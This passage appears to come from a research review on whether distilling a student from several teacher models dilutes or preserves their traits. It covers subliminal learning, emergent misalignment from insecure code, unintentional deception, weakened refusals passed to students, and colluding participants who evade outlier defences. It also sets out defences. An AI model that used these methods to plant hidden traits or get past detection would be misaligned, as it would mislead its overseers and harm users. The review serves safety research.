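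*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) made the method more selective. The developer first checks, again with some noise, whether enough teachers voted for the leading label, typically 60 to 80 per cent. If not, the student doesn't train on that image. On a task with 150 kinds of printed character and 5,000 teachers, the new student was more accurate than one trained by the original method and had a stronger privacy guarantee. Applied to dispositions, this filter would keep the behaviour that most teachers share and discard the prompts on which they differ.

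### When nearly half the teachers are faulty

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024) studied what happens when many teachers are faulty at once in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*. In federated learning, participants train a common model without pooling their data. Here, 20 participants acted as the teachers. Each trained an image classifier on its own data and reported the classifier's class probabilities for a shared set of unlabelled images. A server averaged these probabilities, giving each teacher a 5 per cent weight. It then trained its own model on the averages and sent that model back to the participants as the starting point for the next round.

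Roux and colleagues made nine of the 20 participants faulty. In the mildest test, all nine reported the same randomly chosen label for each image. On a set of small pictures in ten classes, the server's accuracy fell only from 80.2 to 76.9 per cent.

Averaging the participants' weights, the more common method, is far more fragile. Accuracy collapsed when only a tenth of the participants sent random numbers. A weight can be any number, so a single participant can send values large enough to move the average anywhere. Probabilities lie between zero and one, so one participant in 20 can move the average probability for a class by at most five percentage points. Roux and colleagues also proved that the error faulty participants add to each training step is at most proportional to their share of the group.

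A faulty share of 45 per cent can still greatly reduce the server's accuracy. In the most harmful test, the nine faulty participants looked at which class the honest ones favoured and put all their probability on the class least similar to it. If the honest participants saw a ship, for example, the faulty ones might all report a dog. "Dog" would then receive at least 45 per cent of the averaged probability, and "ship" would win only if the honest participants gave it an average probability of at least 82 per cent. The server's accuracy fell to 45.9 per cent. The attackers had advantages that real ones might lack, including a pretrained model to judge which classes were similar.

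The nine had also agreed with one another when they reported random labels, so their agreement alone doesn't explain the difference. The likely reason is that random labels follow no pattern from one image to the next, so the server's model can't learn a rule from them. It can learn "call ships dogs" and apply that rule to new pictures. A disposition is more like a rule than like random noise, so the small loss from random labels is poor evidence that averaging would remove a consistent trait held by nearly half the teachers.

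Roux and colleagues also developed a defence that gives less weight to participants whose reports, across all images and earlier rounds, have deviated from the others'. It restored accuracy to 79.2 per cent against the ship-and-dog attack. They then designed subtler attackers that copied the most misleading honest report for each image. On a harder set with 100 classes, these attackers cut accuracy from 66.8 to 46.4 per cent despite the defence. A bias within the normal range of answers can therefore get past a filter for outliers. The participants in these experiments had similar data, which makes odd answers easier to spot.

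### Chess players who make different mistakes

If teachers' mistakes differ enough, a student can become better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue written records of human games from the website Lichess. The models never received the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Zhang and colleagues rated the models by playing them against three levels of Stockfish, a chess program.

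At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model choose its most likely move almost every time, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the first model at about 1450. The models exceeded their players' maximum rating only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues explained this with a proof for an idealised setting where every player contributes equally. In that setting, a model's expected score at temperature 1 is the average of the players' expected scores, so it can't be higher than the best player's.

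Low temperatures help because weak players often choose reasonable moves but blunder in different ways, so a sound move is more probable in the pooled data than any particular blunder. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, with much larger gains in a few positions.

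The third model did not exceed a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players in its data made mistakes that were too similar. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who often makes mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who often makes mistakes. The moves in the third model's data were indeed less varied in positions that occurred often enough to compare. The explanation is plausible, but the other two models also stopped near 1500, so 1500 might be the limit for networks of this size playing without a board.

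It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from having several players. Moves can vary because players differ or because each player is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature can also improve on a single expert who makes random mistakes. Their chess experiment varied the players' maximum rating, not the number of players, so it can't separate the two sources of variety.

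A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), repeats that low temperature removes errors only if they are uncorrelated. It adds that a student can outperform its sources by learning different subjects from different specialists, if each specialist tends to write about what it knows. This is per-corpus mixing, so it doesn't require averaging.

### Who benefits from combining models

Members of an ensemble can correct one another only where they disagree, and they may disagree more about some people than about others. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained sets of ten networks on the same images, starting each network from a different random point, and averaged their probabilities. The networks predicted age, gender or race from photographs of faces, or signs of disease from chest X-rays.

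Averaging improved overall performance in all 15 combinations of task and group, but its effect on fairness varied. When the networks classified people as at least 40 or younger, the ensemble was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than its average member, but the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions also grew by 2.2 points. On some other tasks the ensemble was slightly fairer than its members, and the effects on X-rays were small. Earlier work by Ko and colleagues found only benefits, but it mostly compared groups defined by the correct label, such as kinds of object, instead of by age, gender or race.

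To test whether disagreement caused the uneven gains, Schweighofer and colleagues built an artificial task of telling T-shirts from shirts. Each input in one group contained the same picture twice, while each input in the other contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment, so a network could rely on either or both. The networks disagreed more about the second group, and only that group benefited from adding networks. When Schweighofer and colleagues gradually replaced the extra picture with random noise, both the disagreement and the uneven benefit shrank.

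This resembles relative compounding, because mistakes the members share make up a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes. Schweighofer and colleagues did not train a student on their ensembles, so their results concern only the combined teachers.

PATE has a similar problem, made worse by its random noise. *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) found that PATE can create differences in accuracy between groups. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) lists the number of teachers and how confidently they vote as two important factors. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) also connects the teachers' confidence to how much the noise disturbs the vote.

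PATE's original noise is much more likely to reverse a close vote than a clear one. Suppose 250 teachers choose between two labels, and the random numbers added to the vote counts average 20 votes in size. The noise reverses the result about once in 800 times if the right label leads by 150 votes, but 28 per cent of the time if it leads by 20. A group that is rare in the records may get closer votes, because each teacher sees only a few of its members. The 2018 filter would avoid many of those wrong labels, but it could also leave the student with fewer examples of that group.

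### Teachers that are all robust

Robustness is perhaps the closest thing to a shared trait in this research. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by including such altered images in the training data. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) compared students of one teacher with students of four teachers that differed only in their random starting points. Every student trained on altered images, with the teachers' averaged probabilities as a target, sometimes blended with the correct labels. The figures below are percentages of test images that the student classified correctly under attack.

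| Teachers' training | Ten classes, one teacher | Ten classes, four teachers | 100 classes, one teacher | 100 classes, four teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.63 | 43.36 | 19.56 | 20.85 |
| Adversarial, cheaper method | 47.05 | 47.51 | 23.44 | 24.64 |
| Adversarial, stronger method | 47.66 | 47.96 | 24.61 | 24.93 |

Four robust teachers passed on more robustness than one in every comparison, but the gains were only 0.3 to 1.2 points, and Maroto and colleagues give no margins of error for them. On the 100-class set, a student with no teacher scored 19.67. One teacher trained with the stronger method raised that by almost five points, and adding three more teachers raised it by another 0.32. With ordinary teachers, using four instead of one made the student less robust on the ten-class set but more robust on the 100-class set.

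This is at most weak evidence that mixing compounds a shared trait. Training on altered images makes the student robust even without a teacher, so its score reflects more than what it inherited. When Maroto and colleagues combined ordinary and robust teachers, the student's performance changed smoothly with the weight given to the robust ones, so any dilution of robustness was gradual.

### Traits without a right answer

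In all these experiments, models are scored against a known answer, such as the digit in an image or the result of a chess game. Cancelling the differences between models improves accuracy only when the answer that remains is usually right. Low temperature helped the chess models because sound moves were more common than any single blunder. For a disposition such as how often to express doubt, there may be no right answer, in which case the most common behaviour among the teachers is no more correct than the others.

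Some of the remedies also require knowing the correct answers. Schweighofer and colleagues used correct labels to set a separate decision threshold for each group, which restored fairness without losing accuracy. The defence of Roux and colleagues works without labels, but it treats distance from the other participants as a sign of fault. If nine of ten teachers flatter their users, the defence would give less weight to the one that doesn't.

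## Experiments with hidden traits and several teachers

The averaging calculation does not cover traits that a student picks up from unrelated material, such as a fondness for owls learned from lists of numbers. Most experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning, use a single teacher. The few that combine teachers or traits suggest that a hidden trait can survive mixing when the teachers encode it in compatible ways, but can fade when they don't, even if every teacher has it.

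### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message, to tell a language model that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue sequences of numbers, discarded every answer that broke a strict number format, and fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but it named owls as its favourite animal more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student trained on numbers from the model without the instruction. The control is useful because even data from a teacher with no preference can shift how likely a student is to show a trait, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found.

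The study, published in *Nature* in 2026, found the same effect for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. The effect also held for more serious traits. One teacher gave harmful answers after being trained on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues had it write step-by-step reasoning and kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. The student trained on these solutions still gave some harmful answers to open-ended questions, while control students did not. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the effect to hacking games, with students trained only on numbers attempting to do so in 58.3 per cent of episodes.

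For a preference to transfer, the teacher and student usually had to come from the same base model. Students trained on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, picked up the teacher's preference if they were also built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not if they were built on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. However, preferences did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights.

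### Why a small step moves the student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version of the argument, with squared error as the loss, shows why.

Suppose a little training has moved the teacher's weights from the common starting point by a small amount d. For a given input, let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

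s = η JᵀJd,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

d · s = η |Jd|²,

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or stays where it is if the teacher's training has not changed its outputs on this input. The input can be about anything, or even be random noise.

The theorem describes the weights as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait grows. It also applies only if the two models started from the same weights. If they started from different random weights, the difference between them is not small, and the same change to a weight affects their outputs differently.

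### Adding the pulls of several teachers

The same reasoning can cover several teachers, although what follows is an extension of the theorem and not a published result. If teacher i has a mixing share wᵢ and training has moved it from the common starting point by dᵢ, the pulls on the student add up:

s = η JᵀJ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_N d_N).

The student therefore moves towards the weighted average of its teachers. Suppose four teachers with equal shares have each moved three units in a common direction and four units in a direction of their own. Their average has moved three units in the common direction but only one in each of the four private directions. This would be relative compounding, since the common part has grown only in proportion to the private parts, not in absolute size. If two teachers have moved in opposite directions, those movements cancel. The theorem's guarantee covers only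 the average of the teachers, and the student can move away from an individual teacher if the others outweigh it.

Real training departs from this picture after the first step, and it rarely uses plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that plain gradient descent failed to pass on the trait in language models, because a few weights with very large gradients drowned out a small but consistent signal. The transfer needed an adaptive method such as Adam, which divides each weight's steps by the usual size of its gradients. With such scaling, the pulls of several teachers no longer simply add.

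### Five teachers with the same ability

The most direct experiment with several teachers is Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. It builds on a demonstration by Cloud and colleagues with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher trained on pictures of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student then trained on random noise and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. It never saw a digit, and nothing ever trained its digit outputs. When Chauhan and Shah tested those outputs on real digits, a student that shared its teacher's starting weights got 64.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. (With another set of random starts the figure was 54.3.)

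They then averaged the extra outputs of several teachers and trained the student on the average.

| Teachers | Student's accuracy, per cent | Information about the digit in the averaged outputs, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 34.8 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 1.84 |

Digit recognition faded about as fast as a trait unique to one teacher would, even though every teacher could recognise digits. Judged by behaviour alone, the trait was shared, so averaging should have preserved it. Chauhan and Shah call the last figure "essentially chance", although it is about twice the rate expected from guessing.

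The averaged outputs for a digit still revealed as much about which digit it was with five teachers as with one (right-hand column), so the information was there but the student could not use it. Averaging also shrinks the differences between outputs, which might have weakened the training signal. Chauhan and Shah tested this by multiplying the average by the square root of the number of teachers, but accuracy with five teachers fell further, to about 14 per cent.

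Their explanation is that each teacher encoded the ability differently. A network turns a picture into a pattern of internal activity, and its last layer converts that pattern into outputs. If the student starts with the same last layer as the teacher, training it to match the three extra outputs pushes its patterns towards the teacher's, and the untrained digit outputs can then use those patterns too. Teachers with different starting weights use different patterns for the same digits, so a student that copies an average of these incompatible patterns learns none of them.

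Other tests in the paper support this account. When Chauhan and Shah froze the student's first layer, so that the student could not adjust its internal patterns, its accuracy fell from 42.3 to 15.2 per cent. Freezing the last layer lowered it only to 38.2 per cent. They also trained a teacher with such large steps that it moved far from the common starting point. That teacher still recognised 94.8 per cent of digits, but its student recognised only 10.4 per cent.

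They also varied the distance between the two starting points gradually and found a correlation of 0.98 between the student's accuracy and a standard measure of how similarly the networks represented digits. Accuracy had fallen about halfway when the similarity was 0.85, but in the test with large steps it had already fallen to chance at 0.89. The similarity score alone therefore can't fully explain the student's accuracy.

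The choice of teachers limits what the experiment shows about mixing. Chauhan and Shah describe the added teachers as independently initialised, which implies that only one teacher had the student's starting weights. Going from one teacher to five therefore also cut that teacher's share of the average from 100% to 20%. They did not test five teachers that all had the student's starting weights. Under the additive reasoning above, the weights of such teachers should have moved in similar directions as they learned to recognise digits, and the ability should have survived.

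Digit recognition is also a skill, and it faded only because the student had to learn it through a hidden route. In the PATE experiments, the teachers passed on the same skill openly by labeling pictures of digits, and the student was more accurate than its teachers were on average. Chauhan and Shah suggest that developers could mix teachers with different starting points to block hidden traits while keeping useful knowledge, but say they have not tested this in a realistic system.

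### Two traits from one teacher

In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied hidden traits that share one set of training data. They gave a single teacher two preferences at once, one for an animal and one for a plant, and had it write number sequences. The preference that came first in the prompt passed to the student much as it would have alone. The second passed on more weakly, especially in small datasets.

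Dong and colleagues then combined data from both prompt orders, so that each trait came first in part of the corpus. The student acquired both traits, more evenly than with either order alone. This is the closest their work comes to mixing two teachers. Both versions of the teacher were the same model and had both traits, in different strengths, so their signals were compatible with each other and with the student. The result is evidence that compatible traits can coexist in a mixed corpus, but it doesn't show what happens to a trait that only one teacher has.

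*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) includes a simple case of this. It starts with 10,000 examples written by a teacher with an animal preference and replaces a varying proportion of them with numbers from a copy of the teacher without the preference. The student's preference rises with the proportion of examples that carry it. This is dilution, although replacing examples also reduces the number that carry the preference.

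The number of examples matters a good deal. Dong and colleagues trained students on datasets of different sizes and compared each with a matched control. They counted a trait as localised if the teacher's favourite gained more than every other candidate on a fixed list. This was true of 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples and 14 with 40,000. For plants, the count rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000. The gain came from more distinct examples, not just longer training, since the preference also grew when they kept the total at 60,000 rows and increased only the number of distinct examples.

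The same happened with a more worrying trait. A teacher whose system prompt made it evil wrote only numbers, and students trained on those numbers then answered 300 questions. Three language-model judges rated 10.7 per cent of the answers as unsafe when the students had trained on 10,000 examples and 33.7 per cent when they had trained on 40,000, compared with 2.0 per cent for the control. Human judges gave similar ratings.

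A low mixing share may therefore offer less protection in a large corpus. A teacher that writes a quarter of 160,000 examples still supplies 40,000, as many as Dong and colleagues needed to make most animal preferences stand out. Whether the other 120,000 would suppress the trait depends on what the other teachers' outputs have in common with it, which Dong and colleagues did not test.

### Traits that are similar but not the same

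When trained on small datasets, the student often acquired a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. A teacher that loved tigers could produce a student that favoured lions, and a dolphin teacher could produce a preference for whales. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measures this effect for sets of 30 colours, animals or cities, using several models and kinds of data. In one example, a teacher that liked emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than that of answering "emerald". In 75.3 per cent of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 56.4 per cent of the tests, an answer from the same group as the favourite, such as the same family of colours, gained more than the favourite did.

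This suggests that mixing teachers could strengthen a trait that is not the main trait of any one of them. If one teacher prefers emerald and another prefers lime, each may push the student towards green. Those effects would add up, while the specific preferences for emerald and lime would dilute each other. Testing only for emerald and lime would miss the stronger preference for green. The paper does not train a student on two such teachers, so this remains a conjecture. Its experiments with several traits in one teacher suggest that opposed traits can make the student's preferences more specific.

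### Different model families

Blank and colleagues offer a reason why hidden traits rarely pass between unrelated models. They found that an instruction to love owls or cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's outputs gives the student a similar vector. Adding that vector to an untrained copy of the model made the preference much more common, and undoing the student's change along that vector removed over half of the effect. Unrelated models represent the same concept with different vectors. Vectors from OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the corresponding traits.

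If they are right, several teachers built from one base and given the same trait would shift the student along nearly the same vector. Laboratories that train specialist teachers from a single base model are in this situation. Teachers from different companies would have different vectors for the same trait, and the trait could fade as digit recognition did. One vector does not explain every case, though. When a teacher passed on an ability to count letters, *Beyond Owls* found that the best steering vector raised accuracy from 27.3 to 48.8 per cent, while the best student reached 59.8.

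Traits can also transfer when the teacher and student have different starting points. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was one of five models (Qwen, Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral), removed every mention of these names from its data, and trained Gemma, an open model from Google, on what remained. With enough data, Gemma ranked the assigned identity first in all five cases, though Claude and GPT required 100,000 examples. Because numbers from any Qwen model might change how Gemma describes itself, they subtracted the effect of numbers from a Qwen teacher with no assigned identity.

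The adjusted score rose for four identities as the number of examples increased from 20,000 to 150,000, but it fell for Claude. Animal and plant preferences also passed between families, but more weakly and less consistently than within a family. Cloud and colleagues tested preferences, so their failures to transfer them between families don't directly contradict the result for identities. Mixing teachers from different companies probably weakens hidden traits, but it isn't safe to assume it removes them.

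### Does the effect depend on low-rank fine-tuning?

Many experiments on subliminal learning with open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition sets how many independent directions the change can take. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is a by-product of this method. In Qwen, a preference for cats passed from teacher to student most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves did so at rank 64. The effect weakened or vanished at much lower or higher ranks, and it vanished when all the weights were trainable. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training.

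Later experiments with the same Qwen model cast doubt on this. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, or step size, at every rank. With the best rate for each rank, low-rank training passed on the preference for cats from as few as 10,000 examples. High-rank training and full fine-tuning still failed with that much data but succeeded with more, and with up to a million examples, full fine-tuning came close to the low-rank results. Repeating the same 10,000 examples forty times worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones, which is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding about distinct examples.

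These results are preliminary, but they fit the theorem, which has no condition on rank, and the results from the digit networks, which did not use LoRA. Rank seems to affect how much data the transfer needs. A developer who fine-tunes a whole model on millions of examples can't rely on the earlier failures as evidence that traits won't transfer.

In the same paper, the preference often appeared only when the system prompt in the test matched the one in training, and this finding may matter more for mixing. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time when tested with that prompt and 12.9 per cent when tested with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model. If each teacher's data came with a different system prompt, a student might show each teacher's trait only under that teacher's prompt. The traits would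 then not dilute one another, and a test without those prompts would miss them. Nief and colleagues worked with single teachers, so this too is untested.

### Many datasets from one teacher

If a mixture preserves what its sources have in common, an investigator could look for a hidden trait by comparing the sources. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, did this with one teacher and ten datasets, the reverse of the usual mix. The teacher had a preference for an animal and wrote datasets such as number sequences, code, solutions to maths problems, news summaries and lists of names, minerals or musical instruments. Training the same base model separately on each dataset gave ten sets of weight changes. The teacher's trait should appear in all ten, while the changes due to each task should differ between datasets.

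Averaging the changes is not enough to find the trait, because the student also learns useful skills from many of the datasets and those changes are larger. Their method, STIFLE, divides the average change in each direction by its variance across datasets. Suppose three datasets push the student by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in the direction of the trait, and by 1, 2 and 6 units in the direction of a coding skill. The average push towards coding is three times as large. Its variance is 4.7, however, compared with 0.0067 for the trait, so after the division the coding skill scores 0.6 and the trait 150. In full, the estimate is

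û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances. Egan and colleagues proved that û points close to the trait if the trait varies much less between datasets than any skill does and doesn't rise and fall with the skills.

To test the method, they estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from a student trained on the tenth. In the cases they plotted, removing the direction at some strength eliminated the animal preference without harming the student's performance on its task. Pushing much further along the same line made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator could identify a trait without knowing what to look for. They used one model, rank-8 LoRA and the same system prompt for every dataset, which helps make the trait consistent. The method also returns a direction even when there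 is no trait.

Egan and colleagues did not try this, but an investigator could apply the same calculation to several teachers instead of several datasets. If the teachers came from one base model and wrote about the same tasks, traits peculiar to one teacher would vary and count as noise, while a trait they all had would stand out. Any skill they had all learned equally well would also stand out, so the investigator would still have to distinguish shared traits from shared skills.

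### Training only on what the teachers agree on

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use agreement among teachers to build training data in *Defense via Consensus*. They start with several datasets for the same purpose, some of which may carry an unwanted trait, and train a separate teacher on each from one base model. They then generate new answers using a rule that combines the teachers' probabilities at each token, and train a fresh copy of the base model on those answers.

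Pooling probabilities would only dilute a trait, so Narang and colleagues use stricter rules. The simplest gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns it, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the base model writes a certain number 2 per cent of the time, and a teacher that likes eagles writes it 3 per cent of the time. If the other teacher still writes it 2 per cent of the time, averaging gives 2.5 per cent, which preserves half of the increase, while taking the minimum gives 2 per cent before rescaling. Another rule uses each teacher's change from the base model. If all the teachers raise a token's probability, it applies the smallest increase, and if they all lower it, the smallest decrease. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. It then rescales the results as well.

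In the test of hidden traits, one teacher was trained on numbers from a model that liked pandas and the other on numbers from a model that liked eagles. Both datasets also included examples that taught the teachers to end their answers with a joke. The method suppressed the animal preferences and kept the jokes. In a more practical test, it reduced unsafe medical advice while preserving the ability to classify what a user wants.

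Narang and colleagues assume that more datasets teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted trait. The rules do not distinguish good shared traits from bad ones, so if every teacher flatters its users, flattery counts as agreement. The minimum can strengthen it. In the earlier example of two teachers whose only common habit is to open with flattery, the minimum keeps 60 per cent for flattery and 2 per cent for each of the other two openings. Rescaling raises flattery to 94 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the geometric mean. The other rule can weaken it. If the base model flatters 40 per cent of the time and uses each of the other openings 30 per cent of the time, this rule gives 60, 30 and 30, and rescaling lowers flattery to 50 per cent.

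## Experiments that vary one source's share of the data

Interleaving should dilute a trait in proportion to its teacher's share of the corpus, at least on prompts like those in the corpus. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing this by mixing data that carry a trait with data that don't, at a range of ratios. Most of them mix datasets rather than teachers, and sometimes one model wrote both the good and the bad examples. In these experiments, the trait often doesn't weaken in proportion as its source's share shrinks.

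### Three possible curves

Suppose a control student shows a trait on 2 per cent of test prompts, and a student trained only on data with the trait shows it on 42 per cent. The invented figures below show three ways the rate could vary when only part of the data has the trait.

| Share of data with the trait, per cent | 0 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 32 | 42 |
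| Threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 42 |
| Early saturation | 2 | 25 | 37 | 40 | 41 | 42 |

Averaging predicts the proportional curve. If there is a threshold, a clean majority protects the student almost completely. With early saturation, a small share has most of the effect, so dilution barely helps until the source has nearly disappeared. For one teacher among four with equal shares, the proportional, threshold and early-saturation curves give 12, 2 and 37 per cent respectively.

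### Bad examples among good ones

Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers on unrelated topics (Betley et al., 2025). This evidence is a better guide to dispositions than most research on data mixing, because the tests measure behaviour outside the subject of the training data.

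In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. One series mixed insecure with secure code, and the other mixed subtly wrong with correct health advice. GPT-4o had written both the good and the bad answers. The students then answered 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money, and another model graded their replies for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

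Both series had a threshold. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 per cent of its corpus to produce even a mild effect. Students trained only on correct answers showed no misalignment. Wang and colleagues warn against treating 25 per cent as a safe limit, because earlier research changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions.

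When only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the students still scored zero on the behavioural test, but they had already changed internally. Wang and colleagues measured this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. The activity of one feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had risen substantially. This feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned students behave better.

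A steady internal change can produce a threshold in behaviour. Suppose bad data raise the log odds of a malicious answer in proportion to their share. A model might start at log odds of −7 (about one malicious answer in 1,100) and reach −2 (12 per cent) when all its data are bad. Its rate would be 0.3 per cent at a quarter share, 1.1 per cent at a half and 3.7 per cent at three quarters, so a small test would find nothing at first. But if the same model started at −1 (27 per cent), the same shifts would raise its rate to 56 per cent at a quarter share, 82 per cent at a half, 94 per cent at three quarters and 98 per cent when all its data are bad, which looks like early saturation. The shape of the curve can therefore depend on how common the behaviour was before training, even when the underlying process is the same.

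Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the curve also depended on the test prompt. They diluted insecure code with ordinary chat, which consisted of messages from a public dataset and helpful replies written by GPT-4.1. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes containing from 0 to 100 per cent code, repeating each run at least three times, and asked the trained models eight open-ended questions. In a second version of the test, the system prompt told the model to put its answer inside a piece of Python code.

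| Misaligned answers, per cent | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No coding cue, any mix up to 90 per cent insecure code | below 0.4 | below 2.1 |
| Coding cue, 20 per cent insecure code | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| Coding cue, 90 per cent insecure code | 25.0 | 43.3 |

Without the cue, the students showed almost none of the trait, even when only 10 per cent of the data was ordinary chat. With the cue, GPT-4o's rate of the trait had nearly levelled off at 20 per cent code, and raising the share to 90 per cent added less than three points. GPT-4.1's rate kept rising with the share of code, though far less than in proportion. An investigator who used only the standard questions, without the cue, would wrongly conclude that dilution had removed the trait.

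These averages hide odd results on single questions. When the user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, its rate of misaligned answers with the coding cue peaked at an intermediate mix and then fell as the share of insecure code grew, which no simple form of averaging predicts. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six students at each of three key ratios, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

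### The student matters too

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied deception, using proportions of bad data closer to what might enter a real corpus by accident. They added bad medical answers to about 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples and trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on the mixture. The test counts a response as deceptive if the model's reasoning agrees with what it believes but its final answer contradicts that belief.

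| Bad examples per 100 ordinary ones | Deception in Qwen2.5-7B, per cent | Deception in Llama-3.1-8B, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 18.9 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 22.8 | |
| 5 | 25.0 | 21.1 |
| 10 | 26.1 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 26.3 | 23.5 |
| 30 | | 30.6 |
| 50 | | 26.7 |

Qwen's rate rises quickly and then flattens, with most of the increase reached by five bad examples per hundred. Llama's rate falls back nearly to the control's level at 50 per cent, so noise explains its results at least as well as the threshold near 30 per cent that Hu and colleagues infer. Each rate is based on about 180 responses, so a gap of seven or eight points between two models could be chance. Qwen's rates rise at every step, which makes the series more convincing than any single rate.

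A second test measured whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. One bad example per hundred left Qwen's honesty score 25 per cent below the untrained model's and more than 30 per cent below the control's. With two per hundred, Llama's score was 10 per cent below the untrained model's but about 40 per cent below the control's. Ordinary training data must have raised Llama's score considerably, so a comparison with only the untrained model would have missed most of the damage. Exam scores would have missed all of it, because Llama's results in general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed within two points of the control's even with 20 bad examples per hundred.

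Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, kept the teacher's share at 100 per cent and varied the strength of its trait. If students learned only the average rate of a trait, a teacher that shows the trait half as often would have the same effect as a full-strength teacher with half the share. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering its internal activity, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student from the same base model on the answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each teacher and student complied with.

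| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2-7B teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| −0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| −0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| −0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

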